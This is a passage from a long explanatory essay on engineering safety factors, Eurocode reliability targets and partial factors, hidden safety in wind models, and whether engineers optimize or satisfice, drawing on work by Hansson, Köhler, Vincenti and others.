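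The wing that broke had carried at least 45% more than the largest load expected in service, so it was hardly dangerous. It failed the test because the requirement of 1.5 times that load is a constraint, and a wing that reaches only 1.45 doesn't meet it. The evacuation test for the same aircraft was also a constraint. All 853 passengers and the crew got out in 78 seconds, according to EASA's *Agency certifies world's largest airliner A380*, but 89 seconds would also have passed. In the wing test, the extra strength had in effect absorbed an error in the analysis, which is one of the purposes on the longer list. Airbus still had to restore the missing strength, which kept the full 50% available for overloads, as Zipay and colleagues would want.

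If the errors in predicted wing strength have a standard deviation of 3%, a wing designed for exactly 1.5 will fail its test half the time, and one designed to be 5% stronger will fail about 6% of the time. By the formula Zipay and colleagues use, 5% more strength everywhere adds about 3% to structural weight, or 3 tonnes per 100 tonnes of structure, whereas the A380's strips and bolts weighed 30 kilograms. On those figures, designing close to the requirement and using the test to find the weak spot was a sensible way to get a light aircraft, even allowing for the embarrassment and the work of modifying wings already built.

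But this works only if the test happens before passengers fly and the weak spot is easy to repair. Boeing had more trouble with its 787. According to Aerospace Testing International, layers of composite material began to separate where the wings join the fuselage during static tests, at loads well below 150%. Engineers had to install reinforcements at 34 places. The designers of a large bridge can't load the finished structure until it breaks, so they have more reason to exceed the requirement by a wide margin.

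The A380 also suggests that a specification doesn't always make engineers satisfice. The rule-makers of the 1930s chose a safety factor of 1.5 because it was good enough, but the wing's designers treated it as a minimum and seem to have come as close to it as their model allowed, much like the program that looks for the lightest rod.

### Dangers without a probability

For the satellites that Sapin and colleagues studied, limiting the probability of failure cost less than applying a generic margin. Hansson nevertheless gives a reason to keep fixed safety factors, based on decision theory's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. Engineers can often assign probabilities to variation in loads and materials, but not to imperfect theory, unknown failure mechanisms or human error. In particular, it is hard to see how they could correct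 a calculation for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong.

People's reactions to a new design are equally hard to quantify. Hansson mentions drivers who went faster or braked later once their cars had better brakes.

Hansson also imagines a shipbuilder with plans for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis finds that sinking is extremely unlikely and that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and an error could be disastrous. He would keep safety factors for the same reason. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (2011), Doorn and Hansson conclude that the two methods complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, but safety factors are still essential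 for dangers that can't be given a meaningful probability.

Critics of fixed factors reply that the same factor can give very different levels of safety. Take two rods with an average strength of 15 kN and a standard deviation of 1.2 kN, each carrying an average load of 10 kN, so that both have a factor of 1.5. One holds a tank whose weight hardly changes (standard deviation 0.3 kN), and the other holds a hoist that jerks (standard deviation 2.5 kN). If the strengths and loads follow bell curves, the tank's rod fails about once in 37,000 cases and the hoist's about once in 28. Muller and Schmid concede that the value of a factor doesn't readily translate into a level of safety. Aircraft rules reduce this unevenness by applying the factor to the largest expected load instead of the average, and many design codes set separate partial factors for different loads and materials.

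The reply is convincing about which rod is safer, but less so about the exact figures. Failures happen at the extreme ends of the curves, where engineers have the fewest measurements. Hansson points out that materials data often can't distinguish between two curves that agree closely in the middle but differ greatly at the ends. The figure of one in 37,000 assumes that the bell curve still holds about four standard deviations from the average, and no workshop has tested enough rods to check this.

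Hansson's argument also has a gap, because it doesn't specify how large a safety factor should be. If a danger can't be given a probability, nobody can calculate whether a factor of 1.5 is enough or whether it should be 3. Extra strength doesn't protect against some dangers at all. A nut can work loose from a thick rod as easily as from a thin one. NASA once claimed a safety factor for the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger, even though their erosion was a sign that the design wasn't working. Zipay and colleagues object to engineers who use a factor of 2.0 as a reason not to test a spacecraft structure, since a high factor can't make up for brittle material or a wrong idea of how the load travels through the structure.

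Safety factors are one of four general practices that Hansson finds across engineering. The others are removing the hazard, having the system shut itself down when something goes wrong, and adding independent barriers in case one fails. The workshop could remove the hazard by standing the machine on the floor, or add a barrier by hanging a slack chain beside the rod, fixed to a different point on the beam, to catch the machine if the rod or its nut gave way.

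## Design codes and the reliability they aim for

The tank's rod and the hoist's rod had the same safety factor of 1.5, yet the hoist's failed more than a thousand times as often. Design codes, the official sets of rules and checks for structures of a given kind, can use partial factors to require a larger margin for an erratic load than for a steady one. Europe's main codes are the Eurocodes, ten standards for buildings and other civil engineering works. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), all 31 countries of the EU and the European Free Trade Association have adopted them, as has the United Kingdom.

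### From probabilities to a pass or a fail

A code's check starts from characteristic values, which are agreed figures for each strength and load. *Calibration* (Köhler, 2020) gives the usual definitions. A material's characteristic strength is the value that only 5% of samples fall below. For a steady load, such as the weight of a floor, the characteristic value is the average. For a changing load, such as wind, it is the level that the year's highest load has a 2% chance of exceeding.

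The designer then divides the characteristic strength by the material's partial factor, which gives the design strength, and multiplies each characteristic load by its own partial factor, which gives the design load. The structure passes if the design strength is at least equal to the design load:

$$\frac{r_k}{\gamma_M} \;\ge\; \gamma_G\, g_k + \gamma_Q\, q_k$$

Here r<sub>k</sub>, g<sub>k</sub> and q<sub>k</sub> are the characteristic strength, permanent load and variable load, and the gammas are the partial factors. The Eurocodes usually set these factors at 1.35 for permanent loads, 1.5 for variable loads and 1.00 for structural steel.

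Suppose the workshop's machine weighs 10 kN and also lifts goods with a characteristic weight of 4 kN. The design load is 1.35 × 10 + 1.5 × 4, or 19.5 kN. The steel's strength averages 250 newtons per square millimetre with a standard deviation of 20, so its characteristic strength is about 217. The designer can check a rod against the design load without calculating a probability. At that characteristic strength, the 10-millimetre rod carries 17.0 kN and fails the check, while the 12-millimetre rod carries 24.6 kN and passes.

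A steel design with a strength factor of 1.00 still has a safety margin, which comes from the low characteristic strength and the factors on the loads. Köhler works out two sets of partial factors that lead to exactly the same beam. One has a strength factor of 1.05, and the other has a strength factor of 1.18 and smaller load factors. A single partial factor is therefore a poor measure of how safe a design is.

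### The reliability index

To choose the factors, the people who write codes need a measure of safety that takes variation into account. The usual one is the reliability index, written β (beta). Suppose strength R and load S vary independently along bell curves, with means μ<sub>R</sub> and μ<sub>S</sub> and standard deviations σ<sub>R</sub> and σ<sub>S</sub>. The gap between them, R − S, then also follows a bell curve. Its mean is μ<sub>R</sub> − μ<sub>S</sub>, and its standard deviation is the square root of σ<sub>R</sub>² + σ<sub>S</sub>². The structure fails when the gap is negative. Beta is the number of standard deviations between the average gap and zero:

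$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_S^2}}, \qquad P(\text{failure}) = \Phi(-\beta)$$

A reliability index of beta (β) corresponds to a failure probability of Φ(−β), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. For ordinary buildings, the Eurocodes recommend a beta of at least 3.8 over 50 years, which means a failure probability of at most about 7 in 100,000.

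Köhler applies this to a hanging rod whose strength has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean and whose load has one of 34%. If the mean load is 1 and the mean strength is m, the rod reaches the target when

$$\frac{m - 1}{\sqrt{(0.10\,m)^2 + 0.34^2}} = 3.8 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 2.63$$

(Köhler prints 2.615, slightly less than the formula gives.) The rod's average strength has to be 2.63 times its average load. The next table keeps that ratio and changes only how much the load varies.

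| Variation in load | Beta if the ratio is 2.63 | Chance of failure | Ratio needed for a beta of 3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.9 | 4 in 10 million | 2.10 |
| 34% | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 | 2.63 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 19 in 10,000 | 3.27 |

The rod with the most erratic load is almost 5,000 times as likely to fail as the one with the steadiest.

Partial factors come from rearranging the same equation so that strength is on one side and load on the other:

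$$\mu_R\,(1 - \alpha_R\,\beta\,V_R) \;\ge\; \mu_S\,(1 + \alpha_S\,\beta\,V_S)$$

V<sub>R</sub> and V<sub>S</sub> are the variations, 10% and 34% for the rod. The weights α<sub>R</sub> and α<sub>S</sub>, here about 0.61 and 0.79, measure how much of the total uncertainty comes from each side. Both sides of the inequality then equal 2.02. The designer would get the right rod by dividing its mean strength by 1.30 and multiplying the mean load by 2.02.

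The weights depend on the strength and the load together, so finding them requires the whole reliability calculation. The Eurocodes avoid this by fixing the weights at 0.8 for strength and 0.7 for load, which is slightly cautious in most cases. With the fixed weights, the rod needs a ratio of 2.74 instead of 2.63, which takes 4% more steel but lets engineers do the check on paper. The same weights give ratios of 2.20 and 3.35 for the other two loads in the table, each slightly more than the load requires.

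Köhler also compares the old method, which uses a single safety factor, with the new one, which uses partial factors, on a beam that carries a steady load along its length and a changing load in the middle. The steady load matters more as the beam gets longer, so no single factor suits every length. Over a range of lengths, the squared differences between each beam's beta and the target add up to 1.88 with the best single factor and 0.026 with the best set of three partial factors.

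### Who chose 3.8

In *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, Köhler (2020) follows the international standard ISO 2394 in describing four levels at which engineers can make design decisions. At Level 1, the designer meets fixed criteria, such as a check with partial factors. At Levels 2 and 3, the designer calculates the probability of failure, in more detail at Level 3, and meets a required reliability. At Level 4, the decision maker weighs costs and consequences and maximizes expected utility. Engineers use Level 1 for ordinary structures, Levels 2 and 3 where the uncertainties are unusual, and Level 4 in exceptional cases. Köhler argues that the rules at the lower levels have to rest, directly or indirectly, on Level 4, because that is the only level at which anyone explicitly considers what the structure is for.

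The engineer Rüdiger Rackwitz, of the Technical University of Munich, called a paper of 2000 *Optimization — the basis of code-making and reliability verification*. For him, the best structure is the one whose benefit exceeds its construction cost and expected damage by the largest amount, as Streicher and Rackwitz (2002), in *Structural optimization*, put it in their objective function. They assume that the benefit doesn't depend on how strong the structure is, since a bridge carries the same traffic either way. The task is then to minimize the expected total cost. Without the costs that strength doesn't affect, it is roughly

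$$\text{minimize} \quad C_1\, m + \frac{C_F \, P_f(m)}{i + w}$$

C<sub>1</sub> is the cost of raising the strength ratio m by one, C<sub>F</sub> is the cost of a failure, including rebuilding, and P<sub>f</sub> is the probability of failure in a year. Dividing the recurring loss by i + w, where i is the interest rate and w is the yearly chance that the structure is no longer needed, converts it to a present value.

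A hypothetical structure has the same variation as Köhler's rod, with the load taken as the highest of each year. C<sub>1</sub> is $10,000, a failure costs $5 million, the interest rate is 3% and w is 2%.

| Strength ratio | Yearly beta | Cost of strength | Expected cost of failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 3.6 | $25,000 | $19,000 | $44,000 |
| 2.86 | 4.2 | $28,600 | $1,400 | $30,000 |
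| 3.20 | 4.7 | $32,000 | $100 | $32,100 |

The cheapest choice is a ratio of about 2.86. The last $1,000 spent on strength to reach that ratio cuts the expected cost of failures by about $1,500, but the next $1,000 would cut it by only about $730. It is therefore cheaper to accept some failures that more steel would prevent.

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international body, derived a table of targets from this kind of analysis. Its *Target Reliability* gives a yearly beta of 4.2 for the most common case, 4.7 where failure has large consequences and safety is cheap, and 3.1 where the consequences are minor and safety is expensive. The target for an existing structure should usually be lower than for a new one, because strengthening something already built costs more. Minimizing cost would be expected to produce targets that depend on the price of safety. *Target reliability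 of new and existing structures*, by Steenbergen, Rózsás and Vrouwenvelder, also uses economic optimization to set yearly targets for both.

On this reading, the code writer maximizes once for everyone, and designers then satisfice within the resulting rules. Köhler's *Target Reliability II* describes this as a game between the code writer and chance. The code writer picks a target, chance determines which structure somebody wants to build, the designer finds dimensions that meet the target, and chance determines the actual loads and strengths.

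The designer in this game doesn't quite satisfice in Simon's sense, though, because Köhler has the designer choose dimensions whose beta equals the target. The code writer's optimum depends on designers using exactly as much material as the rules require. A designer who took the first rod that passed would usually exceed the target, and the structure would cost more than the optimum.

### Limits on risk to life

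Minimizing cost works well when the losses are mainly money. JCSS acknowledges that the best level of reliability becomes controversial when many people could die. Köhler therefore adds a second condition, that society must keep spending on safety until saving one more life would cost more than it is willing to pay. For that limit he uses figures from ISO 2394, which at an interest rate of 3% are about $2.8 million for the United States and $48,000 for Mali, adjusted for purchasing power. If a failure of the structure in the last table would kill five people on average, the American figure would raise the required strength ratio from 2.86 to about 3.0. With the figure for Mali, 2.86 would be more than enough.

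These sums measure what an economy can afford to spend on small reductions in risk. Köhler stresses that they are not the value of a person's life. Even so, the method allows a poorer country to build weaker structures for the same use, and someone has to judge whether that is acceptable. The limit is a constraint on the optimization. Streicher and Rackwitz likewise include an optional maximum probability of failure.

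### Targets taken from existing structures

A committee could use Rackwitz's argument to choose a target, but the Eurocodes' target of 3.8 has a different history. It applies to 50 years and corresponds to 4.7 for a single year if failures in different years are independent. A one-year target of 4.7 allows about a tenth as many failures as the 4.2 that JCSS recommends for the most common case. Köhler reports in his 2020 draft on reliability requirements that he could find no document explaining how 4.7 was derived, and that the value doesn't agree with attempts to derive a target from cost or from the safety of life.

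The Eurocodes allow committees to choose partial factors either from the recommended target or from long experience of building similar structures. According to them, the existing factors are based mainly on experience. A committee often sets the target for the next code at the average beta of structures built to the current one, then searches for the partial factors that bring each type of design as close as possible to that average. This optimization, often done by computer, minimizes the differences in beta between types of design but doesn't check whether the average is too high or too low.

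The usual defence of current codes is that society seems content with the structures it has. Some researchers go further, assuming that the codes are optimal on average and calculating what a failure would have to cost for that to be true. Köhler calls this assumption strong but reasonable, because codes are not so strict that they prevent necessary building, and people appear to accept the risk. But if researchers infer the cost of failure from the code, they can't use it to show that the code is optimal. Public tolerance of current practice shows only that it is good enough.

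Committees also used to relax partial factors after a period of perhaps ten years with few failures and tighten them after many failures. Simon would have recognised the committees as satisficers. In *Structural Safety Criteria*, Köhler (2025) sums up the result in similar terms, writing that structures "are perceived safe and (sufficiently) efficient".

The cost example partly excuses setting a high target without deriving it. Building to a yearly beta of 4.7 instead of 4.2 adds about $2,100 to the expected total cost, whereas building to 3.6 adds about $14,000. A committee unsure of the optimum therefore loses much less by requiring too much strength than too little. However, this holds for one structure where extra strength is cheap. Across a continent's buildings, a few percent of unnecessary material is a great deal of concrete and steel.

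JCSS's target values apply to structures as designed and exclude human error and ignorance, so they don't predict how many buildings will collapse. Köhler regards a probability of failure as a property of the analysis, because a different model of the same beam gives a different number. He considers it a misconception to treat 3.8 as a fact about the building. He sees one advantage in Rackwitz's method. The best strength depends only on how quickly the risk falls as strength increases, so errors that extra steel wouldn't prevent don't change the answer.

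### Hidden safety

If the probability of failure depends on the model, changing the model can change how safe the structure is. Codes use simple models to keep the work manageable, and code writers often chose cautious numbers for them. These cautious simplifications add strength beyond what the stated factors provide, which is called hidden safety. Committees set new factors by reference to structures built with the old models, so they have been relying on this hidden safety without measuring it.

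Teichgräber, Köhler and Straub (2022), in *Hidden safety in structural design codes*, studied what happens when an engineer replaces the Eurocode's wind model with a better one. The code divides a country into wind zones and gives each zone one characteristic wind pressure, although some places in it are windier than others. This pressure is higher than necessary for most places in the zone, so an engineer who measures the wind on site will usually design for a lower pressure.

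The better model is more accurate, so fewer structures end up much weaker than they should be, but it also removes the cautious bias, so structures are weaker on average. The study compared these two effects over a representative set of designs. It considered four parts of the wind calculation, first separately and then together: the wind pressure, the effect of terrain and height (exposure), the effect of the structure's shape, and a structural factor for gusts and swaying.

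| Part replaced by a better model | Average design value | Probability of failure | Extra factor needed on wind load | Average design value with that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure | 0.80 | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
| Exposure | 0.84 | 3.05 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| Shape | 0.92 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| Structural factor | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 1.20 | 0.70 |

With all four improvements, the design value, which measures how much strength a structure needs, would be 38% lower on average than under the ordinary Eurocode method. Structures built to this lower value would all pass the code's check, but their yearly probability of failure would be about four times as high, rising from about 3 in 100,000 to about 13 in 100,000.

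The separate rows show why better information has different results. Teichgräber and colleagues assumed that the correct values for both wind pressure and exposure average 80% of the Eurocode's, so better information removes an equally large cautious bias from each. The pressure values scatter twice as widely around that average, so measuring the wind removes much more uncertainty. This nearly makes up for the lost bias, and failures rise by only 8%. For exposure, there is less uncertainty to remove, and failures triple. The structural factor has no such bias, so a better model makes structures safer.

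The remedy is to calculate how much hidden safety has been lost and make up for it with a higher wind factor. Raising the factor by 20%, from 1.5 to 1.8, restores the original average probability of failure. The required strength is still 30% lower than under the ordinary method, because the accurate model matches strength to where the wind acts. Material savings would probably be smaller, partly because other requirements, such as limits on sway, also determine how much material a structure needs.

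All these figures depend on estimates of each model's error, which nobody knows exactly. Teichgräber and colleagues based their estimates on data and expert knowledge, and they warn that the results are sensitive to the estimates chosen. The direction of the effect is easier to trust than the figure of 4.22, because it holds whenever a cautious bias is large compared with the uncertainty that a better model removes.

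Engineers also use better models to decide whether an old bridge can carry heavier traffic. Straub and Teichgräber argue in *Thinking About Hidden Safety When Assessing Existing Structures* that losing hidden safety matters less in this case. Engineers make a new design thinner when the model improves, but an old bridge keeps its steel, so the model only helps them sort stronger bridges from weaker ones. In the paper's idealized study, none of the structures would have met the ordinary rules after the loads increased. Under the more accurate assessment, 68% passed, and those that failed were less safe on average.

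### The second-generation Eurocodes

Europe is replacing the Eurocodes that these studies describe with a second generation, and designers in much of Europe currently have access to both. CEN/TC 250, the committee responsible for the Eurocodes, set 30 March 2026 as the latest date for distributing the second generation to national standards bodies. Countries have until 30 September 2027 to publish it, and the first generation expires on 30 March 2028. Ireland plans to adopt all the new parts together by the end of March 2027, according to its standards authority, NSAI (2026). In the United Kingdom, the first generation remains the applicable standard until it expires, unless a client or authority specifies otherwise, according to the standards body BSI.

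The new version of the Eurocodes still recommends a beta of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary structures. It offers three formulas for combining steady and changing loads, and each country chooses one. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, tested all three on 810 design situations involving steel, concrete, timber, masonry, aluminium and foundations. The average beta was 3.74 with the strictest formula and 3.51 and 3.48 with the others. With the strictest formula, the beta for individual situations ranged from 2.4 (about 8 failures in 1,000) to 4.5 (about 3 in a million).

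Much of that spread comes from using the same factor of 1.5 for wind, snow, and the people and furniture in a building, although these loads vary by different amounts. When Köhler and colleagues let a computer choose separate factors, the factor rose to 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for people and furniture, and fell from 1.35 to 1.19 for steady loads. The standard deviation of beta fell from 0.46 to 0.24. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* recommends milder changes in the same direction, with a lower factor for the weight of materials that vary little and slightly higher factors for wind and snow.

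Researchers disagree about whether the Eurocodes meet their own target. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports that average reliability generally exceeds it, although a significant share of designs fall short. Part of the disagreement is over whether to count hidden safety in the load values. In *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) found that several countries' wind and snow maps give values on the high side. The Eurocodes meet their targets when the calculation includes this bias. Leaving it out makes the partial factors appear too low, and raising them would use more material for no good reason. Köhler and colleagues are also cautious about their own averages, noting that countries have used the three formulas for about 20 years without any reported increase in failures where the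 weaker ones apply. That is reassuring, but such failures are so rare that their rate could differ severalfold between countries without anyone noticing.

The second generation also gives designers more scope to lower the factors themselves. An annex to the new concrete code allows a smaller partial factor when the designer knows more about the materials and dimensions, for instance because of stricter quality control. *Pathways to Adjust Partial Safety Factors* (2026) gives the formula:

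$$\gamma_M = \frac{e^{\,0.8 \times 3.8 \times V}}{\mu}$$

V is the combined variation in strength, dimensions and the accuracy of the calculation. Reducing V from 15% to 10% lowers the factor by 14%. μ measures how much stronger the finished part is, on average, than the calculation assumes. A cautious calculation makes μ larger, so the designer can use a smaller factor because the concrete has extra strength that the calculation doesn't count.

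## Do engineers stop at the specification?

An engineer whose structure passes every check in the design code could stop there. The best way to find out whether engineers do is to watch them, as Simon recommended. But engineers designing a new kind of machine have no specification to stop at first, because nobody yet knows what is good enough.

### How "good flying qualities" became numbers

Early aviators disagreed about whether an aeroplane should be stable, meaning that it returns to steady flight after a gust without the pilot's help. Walter Vincenti, an American aeronautical engineer and historian, traces the argument in *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?*, published in Invention & Technology. Some designers wanted an aircraft that the pilot only had to steer, like a car. Others, including the Wright brothers, cared more about control and at least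 sensed that a more stable aircraft is harder to manoeuvre. The Wrights' 1903 aircraft was unstable, as were several successful aircraft of the First World War.

During the 1910s researchers came to agree that an aircraft should be "stable, but not too stable", which gave designers nothing to measure. In 1921 an American engineer and a test pilot reported, after two years of flight tests, that pilots generally couldn't tell a stable aircraft from an unstable one. Yet by 1935 engineers thought the need for stability was obvious. Vincenti attributes the change to the demands on pilots. Longer flights tired anyone who had to keep correcting an unstable aircraft, landing speeds had risen, and pilots who flew by instruments or worked a radio needed an aircraft that would hold its course.

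Designers still had to know how much stability was enough. *What engineers know and how they know it* (Vincenti, 1990) has a chapter on the American specifications for flying qualities between 1918 and 1943. Robert Gilruth wrote one of them at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the forerunner of NASA. By 1941 NACA had fully tested 16 aircraft of various types, measuring how each responded to its controls and comparing the measurements with pilots' opinions.

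One measurement was how hard a pilot had to pull on the stick for each extra g of acceleration in a turn. Fighter pilots called anything above 6 pounds per g heavy, so Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* made that the upper limit for light, manoeuvrable types. The limit for transports and heavy bombers was 50. To keep pilots from overloading the aircraft by accident, the paper also required a steady pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the highest acceleration allowed for the structure. For a fighter with an allowable load of 9 g, this gives a lower limit of about 4 pounds per g. A fighter that needed 4.5 pounds per g and one that needed 5.5 would both pass, and neither would be rated above the other.

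Gilruth left out of his requirements any qualities that made no difference to pilots. For example, an aircraft may speed up and slow down in a long, gentle cycle after a disturbance. How quickly this motion died away did not correlate with how well pilots could fly the aircraft, so he set no requirement for it.

The specification came as close to ideal qualities as the design methods of the time allowed. Gilruth expected that later versions might come closer as knowledge grew, as long as performance didn't suffer. This resembles a rising aspiration level in Simon's model, but researchers raised or lowered the standard, and aircraft companies received it as a constraint.

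### Designers at work

The psychologist Linden Ball carried out some of the earliest detailed studies of how engineers design. Ball (1990), in *Cognitive Processes In Engineering Design*, used diaries and interviews to follow seven final-year students through long design projects, and filmed six professional engineers thinking aloud while they worked on a small problem in a laboratory. Both groups tended to concentrate on their first idea instead of comparing it with others.

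Ball, Evans and Dennis (1994), in *Cognitive processes in engineering design*, analysed diaries and interviews from semi-expert electronics engineers working on real projects. The engineers worked top-down, splitting a problem into parts and working out one part in detail before starting the next. Only 12% of their activity departed from this pattern. At each stage they adopted the first satisfactory concept, which was usually not the best, without looking for another to compare it with.

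Professional electronics engineers facing a new integrated-circuit problem also tended to keep an early idea even after it showed faults. They patched it and examined alternatives only superficially, if at all. This goes beyond satisficing, since a satisficer would have rejected the faulty idea and looked for another. One explanation is that recognising a familiar solution makes it harder to recall others. If so, the engineers kept the idea because nothing else had come to mind, not because they had decided that more searching would be a waste of time.

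The findings come from a handful of people. About half were students, and all the professionals worked in electronics. The findings are good evidence that individual designers often commit early to a concept, but they don't show what happens afterwards, when a company has a working design and wants it lighter or cheaper.

### Programs written to do as well as possible

Perhaps designers would compare more options if somebody asked them for the best one. Rosenfeld and Kraus tested something close to this in *Modeling Agents through Bounded Rationality Theories* (2009), studying 98 programs that computer science students wrote to solve two business problems. The students had two weeks, and their grade depended on how well the program performed. After submitting a draft, they learned how it compared with the others and had another week to improve it.

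In one problem, the program has to buy a television. Prices average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and each shop visit costs 15. The best rule is to accept the first price of 789 or less, because at 789 one more visit would save 15 on average, the same as it costs. The cost-counting engineer used the same kind of rule, stopping at the first bracket that cost €1,200 or less.

In the other problem, the program runs a monopoly for 50 periods, choosing the price and quality of its product. Two numbers that affect profit are unknown at the start. A program could work out both from the first two periods' profits and then look up the best settings in a table prepared in advance.

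| Problem and instruction | Programs | Average result | Best program | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television, do as well as possible (total cost) | 14 | 828 | 791 | 789 |
| Television, copy your own habits (total cost) | 27 | 835 | 790 | 789 |
| Company, do as well as possible (profit) | 57 | 41,878 | 58,736 | 61,598 |

No program used the exact optimum for either problem. About 73% of the programs for the television problem bought at once if they found a price below some limit, and otherwise visited a fixed number of shops and took the lowest price they had found. Rosenfeld and Kraus interpret this as an aspiration level that falls when the search goes badly, as in Selten's theory. In the company problem, they found elements of the theory in about 77% of the programs, most of which looked for a satisfactory price before turning to quality.

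The 77% figure is uncertain. About half of those programs searched for a good price and set quality by a fixed formula, which Rosenfeld and Kraus label a trivial case. The three judges who classified the programs counted 9, 14 and 23 that searched for a price and then for a quality. The television results also show that satisficing can differ little from optimizing. Several students told their program to buy at any price under 800, which is a satisficing rule with a limit very near the best one.

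The instruction to do as well as possible made no significant difference in the television problem. The students wanted a high score but didn't work out how to get the highest, so their programs are better evidence of the inability to optimize that Simon described than of a willingness to settle for less. The loss was about 5% in the television problem and over 30% in the harder one. Rosenfeld and Kraus (2011), in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory*, extended the work to negotiations with five and six parameters. None of these was an engineering problem, and engineers in a design office would have had optimization software and colleagues who knew how to use it.

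### Weight, fuel and cost

NASA budgeted $10,000 per pound to find and remove surplus weight on Apollo and $50,000 per pound on the Space Shuttle (about $22,000 and $110,000 per kilogram), according to Zipay and colleagues. Engineers call this work a weight scrub. Zipay and colleagues advise engineers to keep unnecessary weight out from the start, because adding weight later is always simpler than removing it. Their suggestions include using optimization software, selecting stronger batches of material, and setting operating rules that prevent the worst loads.

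NASA could have spent these sums without maximizing, because a spacecraft that is too heavy to carry its payload fails its specification, and engineers will pay a lot to bring it back within the limit. But a weight limit on the whole vehicle becomes an objective for the people who design its parts. Every pound saved on a bracket is available to another designer, so it is worth saving even after the bracket has passed its strength check.

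With a fixed price per pound, engineers also know when to stop removing weight. If removing the next pound from the Shuttle would cost $60,000 and the limit is $50,000 per pound, the engineer should leave it in place. An engineer who follows this rule weighs the gain from more work against its cost, which is neither satisficing nor making the vehicle as light as possible.

Truck makers face similar pressure, since their customers care about running costs and compare fuel consumption. For *Design margins in industrial practice* (2020), Eckert, Isaksson and colleagues worked with Volvo's truck division from 2013 to 2018. Volvo separately manages 34 qualities that customers notice, each with its own expert or small team. Those responsible for fuel efficiency try to get consumption as low as possible across the entire truck, through the engine, the aerodynamics and the weight. For many other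 qualities, the truck has to reach a basic level, and designers then look for a reasonable compromise. The company tries to avoid exceeding what customers expect and will pay for. The same engineers can therefore push one quantity as far as possible while settling for enough of another.

### Whether engineers ought to maximize

George Hazelrigg, an engineer at the US National Science Foundation, argued in the 1990s that design is a series of decisions under uncertainty and that a rational designer chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The designer calculates this by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For a company, the value is mainly profit. Rackwitz used similar reasoning to set targets for building codes, but Hazelrigg wanted designers to apply it directly to their products.

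From this point of view, requirements can only do harm. If X is the set of all possible designs, F is the set that meets the requirements, and U is expected utility, then

$$\max_{x \in F} U(x) \;\le\; \max_{x \in X} U(x)$$

because everything in F is also in X. A requirement that rules out a bad design changes nothing, since a maximizer wouldn't have chosen that design anyway. One that rules out the best design makes the result worse.

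The inequality is true, but it compares designs by the designer's calculated utility. If the workshop's model of the hanging rod omits rust, the design with the highest calculated utility may be a thin rod that fails in ten years, and a required safety factor could rule it out. Hansson gives much the same reason for keeping safety factors.

Paul Collopy and Peter Hollingsworth made a more practical case against requirements, under the name value-driven design. In a large project, the lead engineers usually divide the product's weight and cost among teams and give each team its own limits. Collopy and Hollingsworth argue that this hides trade-offs between teams and raises the cost of the whole product. Suppose a pump is within its weight limit, and its designers could remove another kilogram for €50. A bracket is one kilogram over its limit, and fixing that will cost €2,000. The pump team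 has no reason to save the kilogram, so the company spends €2,000 on the bracket. If the project instead told every team to value each kilogram saved at €500, the pump team would remove a kilogram and the bracket team would leave the bracket as it was. The product would weigh the same either way, but the company would spend €1,950 less.

Cheung, Scanlan, Collopy, Hollingsworth and colleagues, including an engineer from Rolls-Royce, proposed this kind of economic reasoning for airliner engines in *Application of Value-Driven Design to Commercial Aero-Engine Systems*. Most uses of such value models have been pilot studies of satellites, rockets and aircraft, for which a kilogram has a fairly clear price. Driver comfort has no such price, and Volvo's experts judge parts of it by driving the truck.

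Farrokh Mistree and colleagues took the opposite side and built a method that looks for satisficing solutions on purpose. In their compromise Decision Support Problem, some requirements are constraints that the design must meet, and others are goals with target values that it may miss. In a simplified form, the computer solves

$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_i w_i\, d_i \quad \text{subject to the constraints}$$

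where d<sub>i</sub> is the fraction by which the design misses goal i, or zero if it reaches the target, and w<sub>i</sub> is the importance of that goal. Take the folding chair that should hold 120 kg, weigh 4 kg and cost €40. One design holds 120 kg and costs €40 but weighs 4.4 kg, so it misses one goal by 10%. Another weighs 4 kg but holds only 114 kg and costs €44, so it misses two goals, by 5% and 10%. If all the goals are equally important, the heavier chair is better, with a score of 0.10 against 0.15. Any chair that reaches all three targets scores zero, and the method gives no reason to prefer one such chair to another.

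The method therefore optimizes while the targets are out of reach and satisfices once they can be met. It also requires the designer to decide how bad a 10% miss on weight is compared with a 10% miss on price, and Simon and Selten thought people often have no such exchange rate between goals.

*Optimize or satisfice in engineering design?*, a paper that uses Mistree's method, defends satisficing solutions as relatively robust, easy to find and often good enough. Engineering models only approximate reality, and their goals come in different units. The paper proposes accepting designs that meet the necessary mathematical conditions for an optimum but not the sufficient ones. A hiker on level ground, for example, meets a necessary condition for being on a summit but may be in a valley.

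How much the two sides disagree depends on how much they trust the model. Engineers who know what a kilogram is worth and can calculate the effects of removing it lose money by ignoring Hazelrigg and Collopy. But if the value is a guess, the design with the highest score may rank first because of an error. Neither argument shows what engineers usually do. For *Contextual influences on trade-offs in engineering design*, Nickel, Hurst and Duimering interviewed people about the trade-offs in their work because researchers knew little about how designers deal with conflicting goals in practice.

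### Margins on top of margins

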